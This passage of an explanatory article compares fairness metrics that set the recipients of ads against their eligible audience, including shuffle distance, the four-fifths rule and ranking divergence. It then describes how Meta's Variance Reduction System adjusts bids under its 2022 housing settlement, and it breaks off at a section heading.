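# Fairness metrics that compare recipients with the eligible audience: definitions, costs and the link to harm

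## What does it mean to compare recipients with the people who were eligible?

An allocation system decides who receives a limited good, such as a view of a job ad, a place near the top of a recruiter's search results or a subsidised home. One way to judge whether such a system is fair to different demographic groups is to compare the make-up of the people who received the good with the make-up of everyone who was eligible. Suppose a landlord advertises flats on a social network and asks the platform to show the ad to adults in one city, without mentioning gender. Half of those adults are women, but women receive 40% of the showings.

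The adults who fit the landlord's criteria are the ad's eligible audience, and those who saw it are its actual audience. In this example, a tenth of the showings would have to move from men to women for the shares of men and women in the two audiences to match. That fraction is the shuffle distance, one measure of the gap between the audiences. Whether such a gap is unfair is a separate question that depends a good deal on how the gap arose.

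The word "showings" is also ambiguous. Impressions are the number of times the platform displayed the ad, and reach is the number of different people who saw it. Suppose the landlord's ad had 1,000 impressions, with 100 women seeing it four times each and 300 men seeing it twice each. Women then make up 40% of impressions but only a quarter of reach. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) report a similar pattern from a campaign they ran on Facebook in 191 countries to advertise careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Groups of women received about 479 fewer impressions each than groups of men, a quarter of the average. The ad also reached about 228 fewer people in each group of women, more than a third of the average. Impressions understated the difference because the women who saw the ad tended to see it more often than the men who saw it.

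### How an ad auction picks a winner

Each time a user scrolls towards an empty ad slot, the platform holds an auction among the ads whose eligible audience includes that user. The highest bid does not necessarily win. On Meta's platforms the slot goes to the ad with the highest total value, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give this formula:

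total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score estimates how good the ad's text and images are. Suppose the landlord bids $5 for a click and the platform puts the chance of a click at 1%, while a furniture shop bids $3 and the platform puts its chance at 2%. The bid multiplied by the click probability is 5 cents for the landlord and 6 cents for the shop, so with equal quality scores the shop wins despite its lower bid. Baumann, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Online Ad Delivery*, describe this as a subsidy, in which an advertiser pays less to reach the users whom the platform considers a good match.

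In practice, the landlord would probably not choose a price for each user. Under automatic bidding, as the survey *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024) defines it, the advertiser submits a goal and constraints, and software turns them into a bid for every auction, using predictions of how each impression would perform. The software also has to make the budget last. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) describes the now prominent method, which multiplies each value-based bid by a factor that slows or speeds up spending.

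Two details of Meta's version matter for fairness. According to Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, the company uses the advertiser's goal to decide who gets an ad, so an ad meant to drive app installs goes to people who are more likely to install apps. Meta's *Bid Strategy* describes an uncapped strategy in which the company bids automatically for the lowest-cost results, and costs can rise as the cheapest opportunities run out. An advertiser with a small budget may buy only the cheap ones. Advertisers do not see the individual bids or what each user cost them, as Imana and colleagues point out, so a landlord would be unlikely to notice any of this.

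### How a skew arises without discriminatory targeting

Competition from other advertisers can by itself skew who sees an ad. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) gives a small example. Two advertisers have $30 each and bid $1 per showing. One wants only women, and the other bids the same for everybody. Men and women visit the site in turn, and a coin toss settles ties. The neutral advertiser wins every man unopposed but only half of the women. It runs out of money after 40 visitors, having shown 20 ads to men and 10 to women. This effect, called competitive spillover, occurs when other advertisers bid more for one group and make it more expensive to reach, which skews delivery even for an advertiser with no preference.

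Lambrecht and Tucker's STEM campaign is the best-known evidence that spillover happens in real campaigns. The ad was open to both sexes, yet men received over 20% more impressions than women. Women's impressions led to clicks more often (0.167% against 0.131% for men), so lower interest among women does not look like the reason. Price did differ, as Facebook suggested bids about 5 cents higher for women, on an average of 45 cents, and the premium was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44.

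Lambrecht and Tucker call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. They could not observe the auctions, and they paid about 12 cents per click for both sexes. Equal prices would be expected if ads with the same maximum bid lost the expensive auctions, but they don't prove that this happened. The size of the shortfall also depends on the baseline. Women received 44% of the campaign's impressions. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women are 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but hold 44% of its profiles, so the gap disappears when the profile figure is used. Neither figure is an ideal baseline for a campaign that capped the number of viewers in each country. A smaller test on Google's display network in the United States also gave women fewer impressions than men, 36% compared with 51%, with the rest going to people of unknown gender.

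In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) reported a cleaner test the same year. Until then, most of the worry about discriminatory advertising had been about targeting. In 2016 ProPublica reporters bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity", and Facebook later agreed to remove targeting by age, gender and ZIP code for housing, employment and credit ads. Ali and colleagues tested what happens when the advertiser targets everyone. To isolate market effects, they ran one ad repeatedly and changed only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. At very low budgets, over 55% of the people shown the ad were men, compared with under 45% at high budgets.

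Their job ads revealed a different cause. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of work to the same audience, at the same time and with the same budget. The audience reached by ads for lumber jobs was 90% male and 72% white. For supermarket cashier ads it was 85% female, and for taxi driver ads it was 75% Black. Among the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51% to over 72%. Competition alone cannot explain these differences, because every user eligible for the lumber ad was also eligible for the taxi ad, and the same rival advertisers were bidding. The design also works without knowing the exact make-up of the eligible audience. If two ads share an eligible audience but the groups they reach differ in make-up, at least one of those groups must also differ from the eligible audience.

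The remaining explanation is optimisation for relevance. The platform shows an ad to the people it predicts will respond, and those predictions differ between demographic groups. Ali and colleagues showed that the predictions did not have to come from users' reactions to the ad. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads were open to all US users, the "male" squares went to an audience that was 58% men and the "female" squares to one that was 44% men. Since the squares looked alike to people, an automated reading of the image must have steered the delivery. The researchers studied their own ads, on which they spent about $8,500, and do not claim to know how housing or job ads are delivered in general.

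The choice of bidding goal can also matter. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) studied two Google Search campaigns that a US state agency ran for small-business support, identical except for their bidding goal. The agency wanted an even split between men and women. Among users with a gender label, men received 55% of impressions over 31 weeks in the campaign that maximised clicks, and just under 49% in the one that maximised further clicks within the website. Men clicked on the ad more often, while women were marginally more likely to go on to use the site. This is consistent with the difference in impressions, but Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause.

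In 2022 Meta settled with the US Department of Justice and agreed to build its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which changes bids to bring a housing ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. In October 2026 a lawyer for the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann reported that the Netherlands' human rights institute had found gender discrimination in Meta's delivery of job ads, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*.

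### Three criteria that cannot all hold

Suppose the landlord's 40% came from relevance, because men were more likely to click. Whether the ad is still unfair depends on the definition of fairness. The table reduces the example to 200 eligible people, each of whom sees the ad at most once.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 100 | 100 |
| Would click if they saw the ad | 20 | 30 |
| Saw the ad | 40 | 60 |
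| Saw the ad and clicked | 16 | 24 |

Statistical parity requires that every group receive the good at the same rate. The ad fails this criterion because 40% of eligible women saw it, compared with 60% of eligible men. Comparing recipients with the eligible audience is essentially a test of statistical parity.

The base rate is the share of a group that would respond to the good or qualify for it, here 20% for women and 30% for men. Equality of opportunity requires that the people who would respond or qualify receive the good at the same rate in every group. The ad passes because it reached 16 of the 20 interested women and 24 of the 30 interested men, or 80% of each. Predictive parity requires that the same share of recipients in every group respond as hoped. The ad passes again because 16 of the 40 women and 24 of the 60 men who saw it clicked, or 40% of each.

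The platform could achieve statistical parity by showing the ad to 50 women and 50 men. If it still reaches 80% of the interested people in each group, 16 of the 50 women click (32%) and 24 of the 50 men do (48%), so predictive parity fails. It could bring both click rates back to 40% by including 20 interested people in each group of 50. The ad would then reach all of the interested women but only two thirds of the interested men, so equality of opportunity would fail.

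No cleverer allocation avoids this. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, derive the conflict from an identity that holds within each group:

share of recipients who respond = share of responders who receive the good × base rate ÷ share of the group that receives the good

For women in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4. Statistical parity makes the last term equal across groups, and equality of opportunity does the same for the first term on the right. If the base rates differ, the left-hand side must differ too, unless the good reaches no responders, so any two of the criteria can hold together but not all three.

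One argument against statistical parity is that it rules out perfect prediction. A platform that knew exactly who would click would show the ad to 20 women and 30 men, and women would again receive 40% of the showings. But nobody can observe whether a person who never saw an ad would have clicked on it, and statistical parity does not need that information. Bargh (2026) explains in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it for this reason, but still urges people to check for unequal base rates before relying on it. Clicks may also be a poor measure of who is eligible, because people may need a flat or be qualified for a job without being likely to click on ads. Finally, unequal base rates do not justify a skew caused by competitive spillover. In the STEM campaign, women saw the ad less than men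 even though they clicked more.

Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues at Meta note in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that an advertiser's targeting can be treated as a qualification test. Everyone in the eligible audience then qualifies, so the base rate is 100% in every group and equal delivery satisfies both equality of opportunity and statistical parity. They also allow that targeting may be only a rough description of who might be interested. Treating it as a qualification test seems more natural for a good that every eligible person should have a fair chance at, such as news of a vacant flat, than for an ad that most people would rather not see.

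Accepting statistical parity as the right target leaves open two questions that Imana and colleagues ask about any fairness intervention: whether its metric tracks a reduction in harm, and how much utility it gives up, meaning what the platform, the advertiser or the recipients gain from the allocation. The landlord's ad shows why neither answer is obvious. In the version with 1,000 impressions, the platform could raise women's share to half by showing the ad a fifth time to the same 100 women, but no additional woman would hear about the flats. Parity could also reduce utility, since a platform with perfect predictions would get 50 clicks from 50 showings, but at most 45 if it had to split those showings evenly.

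## How is the gap calculated, and who counts as eligible?

In the landlord's example, half of the eligible adults are women, but women receive 40% of the showings. Several formulas turn those two figures into a measure of the gap, and the choice of formula can change which of two ads looks worse. Women's share of the eligible audience also depends on choices about who counts as eligible and whether everyone eligible counts equally.

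### Shares and shuffle distance

Meta's metric starts from two shares for each group, which Timmaraju and colleagues define as follows:

delivery ratio = the ad's impressions among the group ÷ all of the ad's impressions

eligible ratio = impressions of any ad among eligible members of the group ÷ impressions of any ad among everyone eligible

If every eligible person sees the same number of ads, the eligible ratio is the group's share of eligible people. The examples use this assumption for now.

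Subtracting the eligible ratio from the delivery ratio gives −10 percentage points for women and +10 for men. The shuffle distance combines these differences into one number:

shuffle distance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

For the landlord's ad, the gap is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10. The formula halves the sum because every misplaced showing appears in it twice, as a surplus for men and as a shortfall for women. Adding up only the shortfalls of the under-served groups gives the same answer.

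With two groups, the difference for either one equals the distance. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) therefore describes simple ratios for gender and the shuffle distance for race, which Meta estimates and sorts into four categories: Black, Hispanic, White and Other. Suppose these groups make up 15%, 20%, 55% and 10% of the eligible audience and receive 10%, 15%, 60% and 15% of the showings. Each share is off by 5 points, so the distance is 0.10. It would also be 0.10 if Black users received 5%, White users received 65% and the other two groups received exactly their shares. Black users would then receive a third of their proportional share of showings, compared with two thirds in the first case.

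The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) with Meta refers to the Earth Mover's Distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, as if moving piles of soil. If moving a showing takes the same work between any two groups, this equals the shuffle distance. The general version can also count some moves as more work than others. With age bands, for example, it could treat a showing that should have gone to a 20-year-old as a bigger error if it went to a 60-year-old than if it went to a 30-year-old.

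### The four-fifths rule

US employment regulators have long used a ratio to compare groups' selection rates. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures. Under these guidelines, agencies will generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

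A selection rate is the number of people selected from a group divided by the number who applied. Dividing one group's rate by another's cancels out the total numbers of applicants and selections, so shares are enough to calculate it:

rate ratio = (group's delivery ratio ÷ its eligible ratio) ÷ (the same quotient for the group with the highest rate)

In the landlord's example, the first quotient is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for women and 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 for men. The rate ratio is 0.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.67, well below four fifths. The rule compares women with men, who received more than their share of the showings. Readers can easily mistake the women's quotient of 0.8 for this ratio, but it only compares what women received with their own share.

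Timmaraju and colleagues test Meta's system with a shuffle-distance threshold of 10% and measure its success by coverage, the percentage of ads that meet the threshold. The landlord's ad just meets this threshold but fails the four-fifths rule. To pass the rule with two equally large groups, the ad would have to give women at least 44.4% of the showings, a distance of at most 5.6%. The 10% threshold therefore allows almost twice the gap that the four-fifths rule allows in this case.

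The rule is a guide for enforcement and has exceptions. A smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's actions discouraged a particular group from applying. A larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical. An employer can also defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, for example with data showing that test scores predict job performance.

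The rule's legal standing in the United States is now in doubt. A Justice Department opinion dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they base liability on unequal effects alone and so push employers to take race into account. The Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, a proposal to rescind the guidelines themselves has gone to the White House for review. The opinion did not itself change the statute or the regulations, and private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, as an employment lawyer explains in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. The rule never covered ad delivery,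 so it is useful here mainly as a familiar benchmark.

### Skew and divergence in rankings

A recruiter who searches for candidates gets an ordered list, and people near the top are more likely to hear from the recruiter. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the measures that they developed for this problem at LinkedIn. The simplest is skew, which they calculate for one group and the first *k* results:

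skew at *k* = ln(group's share of the top *k* ÷ its desired share)

If the landlord's figures described a list of candidates, the skew would be ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) = −0.22 for women and ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.18 for men. A negative value means that the group has less than its desired share. The logarithm makes halving and doubling a group's share equally large errors with opposite signs, at −0.69 and 0.69. (The worked example in the LinkedIn paper gives −0.3 for a halved share, which is the base-10 logarithm, although the formula calls for the natural one.)

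Skew has to be worked out separately for every group and every cut-off. Geyik and colleagues deal with the first problem by reporting the lowest and highest skew among the groups. For the second they use a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the groups' skews, weighted by the share each group received:

divergence = the sum, over all groups, of delivered share × ln(delivered share ÷ eligible share)

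For a 40/60 split against a 50/50 target, the KL-divergence is 0.4 × (−0.223) + 0.6 × 0.182, or about 0.020. The normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) covers a whole ranking. It is a weighted average of the divergences for the top result, the top two, the top three and so on, in which the divergence for the top *i* results has the weight 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1).

NDKL depends on the order of the list as well as its make-up. For example, a list might have ten candidates, four of them women, and a target of 50/50. If men and women alternate from the top, starting with a man, and the two remaining men come last, the NDKL is about 0.16. If all four women come last, it is about 0.54. The shuffle distance for the full list is 0.10 for both orders.

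Geyik and colleagues acknowledge that an NDKL score is hard to interpret and cannot show which group is disadvantaged. A score of zero is also unrealistic. The first result on any list is either a man or a woman, so the top position alone can never match a 50/50 target. In the alternating list, that position accounts for nearly all of the 0.16. It is probably safer to compare the NDKL of two lists with the same length and target than to read much into a single score.

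### Small groups

The choice of formula matters most when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience but receives 2% of the showings. The table compares this case with the landlord's ad and with a third case in which the small group receives no showings.

| | 50% of the eligible, 40% of the showings | 10% of the eligible, 2% of the showings | 10% of the eligible, no showings |
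|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle distance | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Skew for the group | −0.22 | −1.61 | minus infinity |
| Divergence | 0.020 | 0.051 | 0.105 |

The second case is a little better than the landlord's ad by shuffle distance but much worse by every other measure, since the group gets only a fifth of its share. Both results are correct. Shuffle distance counts the showings that went to the wrong group, which were 100 out of 1,000 in the first case and 80 in the second. The rate ratio compares the rate at which group members are shown the ad with the rate for everyone else, and in the second case the group's rate is less than a fifth of everyone else's.

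The rate ratio seems closer to what people usually mean by discrimination. A group's shortfall can't exceed its share of the eligible audience, so a small group can add only a little to the shuffle distance. If 8% of an ad's eligible audience is Black and no Black user sees the ad, the distance can be as low as 0.08, which meets a 10% threshold. Combining groups can hide a shortfall completely. Meta's "Other" category contains everyone it does not classify as Black, Hispanic or White, so a shortfall among Asian users could go undetected if Native American users were overrepresented by the same amount.

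But ratios can vary widely by chance when numbers are small. Timmaraju and colleagues report only on ads with at least 300 impressions. Suppose an ad has 300 impressions, and each independently has a 10% chance of going to a member of the 10% group. The group would receive 30 on average, but about one time in seven it would receive 24 or fewer by chance, which is low enough to fail the four-fifths rule. The shuffle distance would almost never exceed 0.05. This may be a good reason to prefer the distance for steering a system that handles many small ads. It is a weaker reason to rely on the distance alone to judge the outcome, because a regulator could pool a small group's ratios over many ads.

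### Four possible baselines

All of these formulas take the eligible shares as given, so the gap depends on who counts as eligible. Suppose a city rents out 1,000 subsidised homes, 300 of them to Black households, and that Black households make up 20% of the city's population, 30% of the applicants who meet the rules and 40% of the city's homeless households. Their share of the homes is then 10 percentage points above the first baseline, equal to the second and 10 points below the third. The shuffle distance is 0.10 for both the first and third baselines, although the gaps are in opposite directions.

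The general population is the easiest baseline to find, since a census provides it, but it includes many people who could not use the good or do not want it. Another baseline is people in need. If a subsidised home matters mainly to people who lack a decent one, it makes sense to compare the recipients with those people. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, point out that the usual fairness metrics assume a favourable decision is worth the same to everyone who gets it. Their counterexample is a medical treatment that helps patients who have a disease and harms others through its side effects. However, to use need as a baseline, someone has to define and measure it, and may do so better for some groups than for others.

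A baseline of qualified applicants is common in recruitment. LinkedIn, for example, used the gender mix of the candidates who matched the recruiter's search criteria. The Supreme Court rejected a different baseline in *Wards Cove*, a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. Most of the cannery workers were not white, while most workers in the other jobs were, and an appeals court had accepted this contrast as enough for an initial case of disparate impact. The Supreme Court reasoned, as the Office of Legal Counsel recounts, that many employers could protect themselves from such comparisons only by adopting racial quotas. The Court also required the plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that had caused the disparity. Congress later reversed the part of the ruling on who must prove a business justification, but left this requirement in place.

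Meta's baseline is the people who fit the advertiser's targeting. Timmaraju and colleagues give several reasons for this choice. Targeting limits the audience to people the advertiser can serve, such as those in the right region, and keeps the ads reasonably relevant. Targeting is also independent of the ranking algorithms whose effects the metric is supposed to detect. Finally, Meta restricts what housing, employment and credit advertisers can target, which makes it harder for them to build discrimination into the baseline. For example, if they target by location, they must include at least a 15-mile radius.

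Meta agreed on this baseline with the US government but also presents arguments against it. The baseline ignores how interested people are in the ad, whereas assessments of hiring consider qualifications and assessments of lending consider financial circumstances. If one group is much less interested in a certain kind of work, spreading the ad evenly may displace ads for other jobs that its members would rather have seen. The metric also doesn't separate the causes of a gap, which *Wards Cove* requires plaintiffs to do. Meta designed its system to reduce a gap whether it came from competition between advertisers, a spike in traffic, chance or users' behaviour, because these causes are hard to tell apart.

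### Weighting people by how much they use the platform

Under the settlement, a user is eligible if they fit the ad's targeting and have seen at least one ad of any kind on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger in the last 30 days. Each eligible user is weighted by the total number of ads they saw in that period, so someone who saw 300 ads counts thirty times as much as someone who saw ten.

Weighting people by how many ads they saw can change the result. Suppose the landlord's eligible audience contains 500 women who each saw 200 ads in the last month and 500 men who each saw 300. The women account for 100,000 of the 250,000 impressions, so their eligible ratio is 40%. If 40% of the landlord's ad showings go to women, the shuffle distance is zero, although it would be 0.10 if everyone counted equally. With 1,000 showings, the ad appears an average of 0.8 times per woman and 1.2 times per man.

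Meta cannot know in advance which users will open its apps while an ad is running, so it uses the weighting to estimate this from recent impressions. Once the ad has finished, Meta can use the record of who had the chance to see an ad during that time.

Weighting the baseline also helps separate the auction's effect from differences in how much people use Facebook. If the platform filled each user's ad slots at random from the ads they were eligible to see, people who scroll more would see the landlord's ad more often, and women would get about 40% of its showings. The weighted baseline approximates this result, so a gap between it and the actual audience points to something the auction added.

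Weighting by activity makes the eligible ratio a reasonable baseline for testing an auction, but a poor one for judging whether everyone has a fair chance to hear about a flat. People who rarely use the platform have fewer chances to see the ad, and the weighting builds this disadvantage into the baseline. If poorer people see fewer ads because mobile data is expensive, for example, a group with many poor members will have a smaller eligible ratio. Even when two groups are equally active overall, the platform can match the baseline by showing the ad mostly to the heavy users in each. Imana and colleagues point out that the settlement adds to this problem by counting impressions instead of people.

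### Equality of opportunity or statistical parity?

Timmaraju and colleagues interpret their metric as equality of opportunity or as statistical parity, depending on whether targeting counts as a qualification test. Their argument closely follows an earlier one by Geyik and colleagues, but in the earlier version the two criteria use different baselines. Suppose a jobs site has 1,000 candidates, half of them women, and 300 of them match a recruiter's search, 60% of them women. Equality of opportunity takes the desired shares from the candidates who match, giving a target of 60% women, while statistical parity takes them from all candidates, giving a target of 50%. The choice of criterion therefore changes who appears at the top of the list. In Meta's version, the baseline, the target and the ads that people see are the same under either interpretation.

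The name still matters because "equality of opportunity" sounds like a stronger justification, one that suggests the system has accounted for relevant differences between people. Whether it has depends on how much the targeting reveals about those differences, and targeting for housing ads reveals little. A landlord can choose a large enough area and some permitted interests, but a person there may not want to move or may be unable to afford the rent. Restricting the targeting options makes the targeted audience a safer baseline but a less informative test of who is qualified. A recruiter's search criteria are usually closer to qualifications, though they too can leave out good candidates.

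Weighting by activity creates a further problem for both readings. Timmaraju and colleagues say that under an equitable outcome, each eligible individual has an equal chance of receiving an impression, whatever their race or gender. But in the example with 500 women and 500 men, the metric shows a perfect match even though the ad appears 50% more often per man than per woman. Equality of opportunity and statistical parity are both usually defined over people, and in that sense neither holds here. Meta's metric is closer to a test of statistical parity between ad slots, where a slot that opens in front of an eligible woman should be as likely to show the ad as one that opens in front of an eligible man. Timmaraju and colleagues do say that the mapping is rough, and the difference disappears for groups that use the platform equally.

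### Inequality that comes in with the baseline

A system can match its eligible audience perfectly and still pass on an earlier inequality. *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case in which the Supreme Court first recognised disparate-impact claims under US employment law, illustrates this. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, but neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court found that such requirements could be unlawful even without discriminatory intent if they acted as "built-in headwinds" for Black workers.

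In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply to an employer that requires a diploma. Thirty of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants have one, and the employer hires a third of the diploma holders in each group, or 10 Black and 20 white workers. If only diploma holders count as eligible, the Black hiring rate divided by the white hiring rate is 1. If all applicants count, it is 0.5. The diploma requirement causes the entire disparity, but the ratio doesn't show it when eligibility is defined as having a diploma.

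Location can do the same for housing ads. Suppose a quarter of a metropolitan area's adults are Black, but only 10% of those in the circle around the suburb where the landlord's flats are. If 8% of the ad's showings go to Black users, the shuffle distance can be as small as 0.02. Compared with the whole area, the share going to Black users is 17 points too low. The choice of circle, combined with a long history of who lives where, accounts for 15 of those points, and the platform's delivery for only 2. A minimum radius of 15 miles makes such cases less extreme but does not prevent them.

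The four-fifths rule has some protection against a distorted pool. The EEOC guidelines make exceptions for discouraged applicants and atypical recruiting. They also allow agencies to infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no data and has fewer workers from a group than expected from the relevant labour market. Meta's main protection is its restrictions on how advertisers target ads, but these cannot correct for where people live or how much they use the platform.

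The strongest objection to the obvious response, a broader baseline, is that it would hold Meta responsible for the location of the landlord's flats, which Meta did not choose. To give Black users a quarter of the showings, Meta would have to show the ad much more often to each Black user inside the circle. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further and argues that holding employers to account for disparities they did not intend amounts to a qualified demand for racial proportionality. The Office would presume that requirements such as aptitude tests are related to the job, so most requirements would belong in the definition of eligibility and the narrower baseline would usually be right. Under *Griggs*, however, an employer first has to justify the requirement.

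For a platform, it is possible to avoid choosing only one baseline, because differences in shares add up:

delivered share − population share = (delivered share − eligible share) + (eligible share − population share)

In the suburban example, this is −17 = −2 − 15. Publishing both parts would show how much of the gap comes from the delivery system without implying that the rest does not exist. The shuffle distance that Meta uses measures only the first part.

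## How did Meta build such a metric into its ad auction?

Meta adopted its metric to settle a civil rights case. The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. According to the settlement between the Department of Justice and Meta, an official at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint in August 2018 alleging that Facebook's advertising system violated the Act. HUD issued a formal charge in March 2019. Facebook asked for a federal court to decide the matter, which obliged the government to sue, but the two sides postponed the deadline so that they could negotiate. The Justice Department sued on 21 June 2022 and filed the settlement the same day. *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* describes the suit as the department's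 first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Act.

### What Meta agreed to

The government alleged that Meta encouraged housing advertisers to target users by features such as race, religion and sex, as Reuters (2022) reported. It also alleged that, in delivering the ads, Meta fed information about users' sex and race into the algorithms that predict which ad is most relevant to whom. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the complaint attributed the gap between eligible and actual audiences to these algorithms. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled, so no court decided in this case whether such a gap violates the Act.

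Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. It also agreed to withdraw from housing ads its Special Ad Audience tool, which built an audience of people who resembled, for example, an advertiser's existing customers. Meta could no longer offer housing advertisers any targeting option that described a protected group or was closely related to one, and it had to give the government 30 days to object before adding a new option.

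Meta had to build the VRS for ad delivery. In the settlement, "variance" means the gap between the two audiences, not the statistical quantity. The system covers all housing ads, including those for mortgages, home insurance and appraisals, but it deals only with sex and estimated race or ethnicity, not with religion, disability or familial status.

Meta and the government signed the settlement before they knew how well such a system could work. They gave themselves until December 2022 to agree on numerical targets, with monthly meetings about Meta's progress. If they had not agreed, the settlement would have lapsed at the end of the year and the government could have gone back to court. The agreement on targets, dated 6 January 2023, extended the settlement to 27 June 2026.

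### The coverage targets

Each target is a minimum level of coverage for a given shuffle-distance threshold. The targets took effect in stages, with the main ones due by the end of 2023. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks Meta's results against the targets. The table shows the targets that applied in 2024 and the results for May to August of that year, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

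| Shuffle distance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The first target for race, for example, allows almost a fifth of the ads with at least 300 impressions to exceed a distance of 10%. The targets are a little stricter for larger ads, probably because the system has more time to correct their delivery. Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, explains in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that the VRS takes its first measurement only after a large enough group of people has seen the ad. An ad with 300 impressions may have almost finished running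 by then, and chance also has a larger effect on the makeup of its audience.

### How the system chooses which bids to change

The VRS changes bids just before the auction, without altering Meta's predictions of who will click. For each housing ad in an auction, it estimates which groups the ad has under-served so far and whether the user about to see an ad belongs to one of them. Timmaraju and colleagues describe how it makes both estimates without looking up the user's sex or race.

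While an ad runs, the VRS counts its impressions for each group. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code. The system totals impressions by group in batches and adds random noise to protect privacy before it updates the ad's counts. It then subtracts each group's eligible ratio from its delivery ratio, but passes only the sign of the result to the next stage. That stage therefore treats an ad the same way whether women are 1 or 20 percentage points below their share of the eligible audience.

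Information about the user comes from a separate model that Meta trains to predict clicks. One half of this model processes data about the ad, and the other half turns data about the user into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the user's characteristics and behaviour. Meta does not use sex, race or anything derived from them as inputs, and it recalculates the embeddings every day.

Excluding these attributes protects people from having their race or sex read directly from a record, but it does not remove all information about either. The VRS depends on some of that information remaining. If the embeddings of men and women looked the same, it could not identify which impressions would narrow a gender gap. In effect, the system learns to recognise people who behave like members of the under-served group.

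The embedding and the signs go to a controller, a neural network that chooses between adjusting the ad's bid up and leaving it alone. There is one controller for gender and another for race. Meta trains them by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow. The reward for each batch of impressions is:

reward = impressions that went to under-served groups − impressions that went to over-served groups

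Suppose a batch contains ten impressions of an ad that has under-served women, and seven of them go to women. Ignoring the noise, the gender controller's reward is 7 − 3 = 4. The controller receives only this total, which doesn't show which seven of the ten decisions were right. Timmaraju and colleagues solve this problem by training the network to give each of the ten users a score so that the scores add up to the reward. Many sets of scores would fit a single batch, but over many batches, users who resemble those in high-reward batches end up with higher scores.

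The training data come from a simulator that replays logged auctions with randomly chosen adjustments. Meta keeps only the batches in which every adjustment was upward. It also adds a copy of each batch with the signs of the gaps and the reward reversed, so that each group is under-served as often as over-served in the training data. The trained controller estimates only whether an upward adjustment is worthwhile now, because its decision about one user doesn't affect who opens the app next.

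Since a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, the ideal score for a user is the probability that they belong to an under-served group minus the probability that they don't. A user with an 80% chance of being a woman should score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 when women are under-served. The controller raises the bid if the score is above zero, meaning the user is more likely than not to belong to an under-served group.

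This rule works well for two groups of similar size but could be a problem for small ones. Suppose an ad has under-served only Black users, who make up 15% of its eligible audience, and a user's behaviour suggests a 40% chance that they are Black. Showing the ad to users like this would raise the Black share of the people who see it. But the ideal score is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the controller does not raise the bid. How often this happens depends on how well the embeddings predict race, which Timmaraju and colleagues do not report.

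The system then combines the two controllers' outputs by an equally weighted vote. A tie means no adjustment, so the bid goes up only if both controllers vote to raise it. If an ad has under-served women and Black users, the race controller may vote to raise the bid for a Black man while the gender controller does not, and the bid stays the same. Timmaraju and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the controller with the larger gap, but equal weights performed best.

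### One auction with numbers

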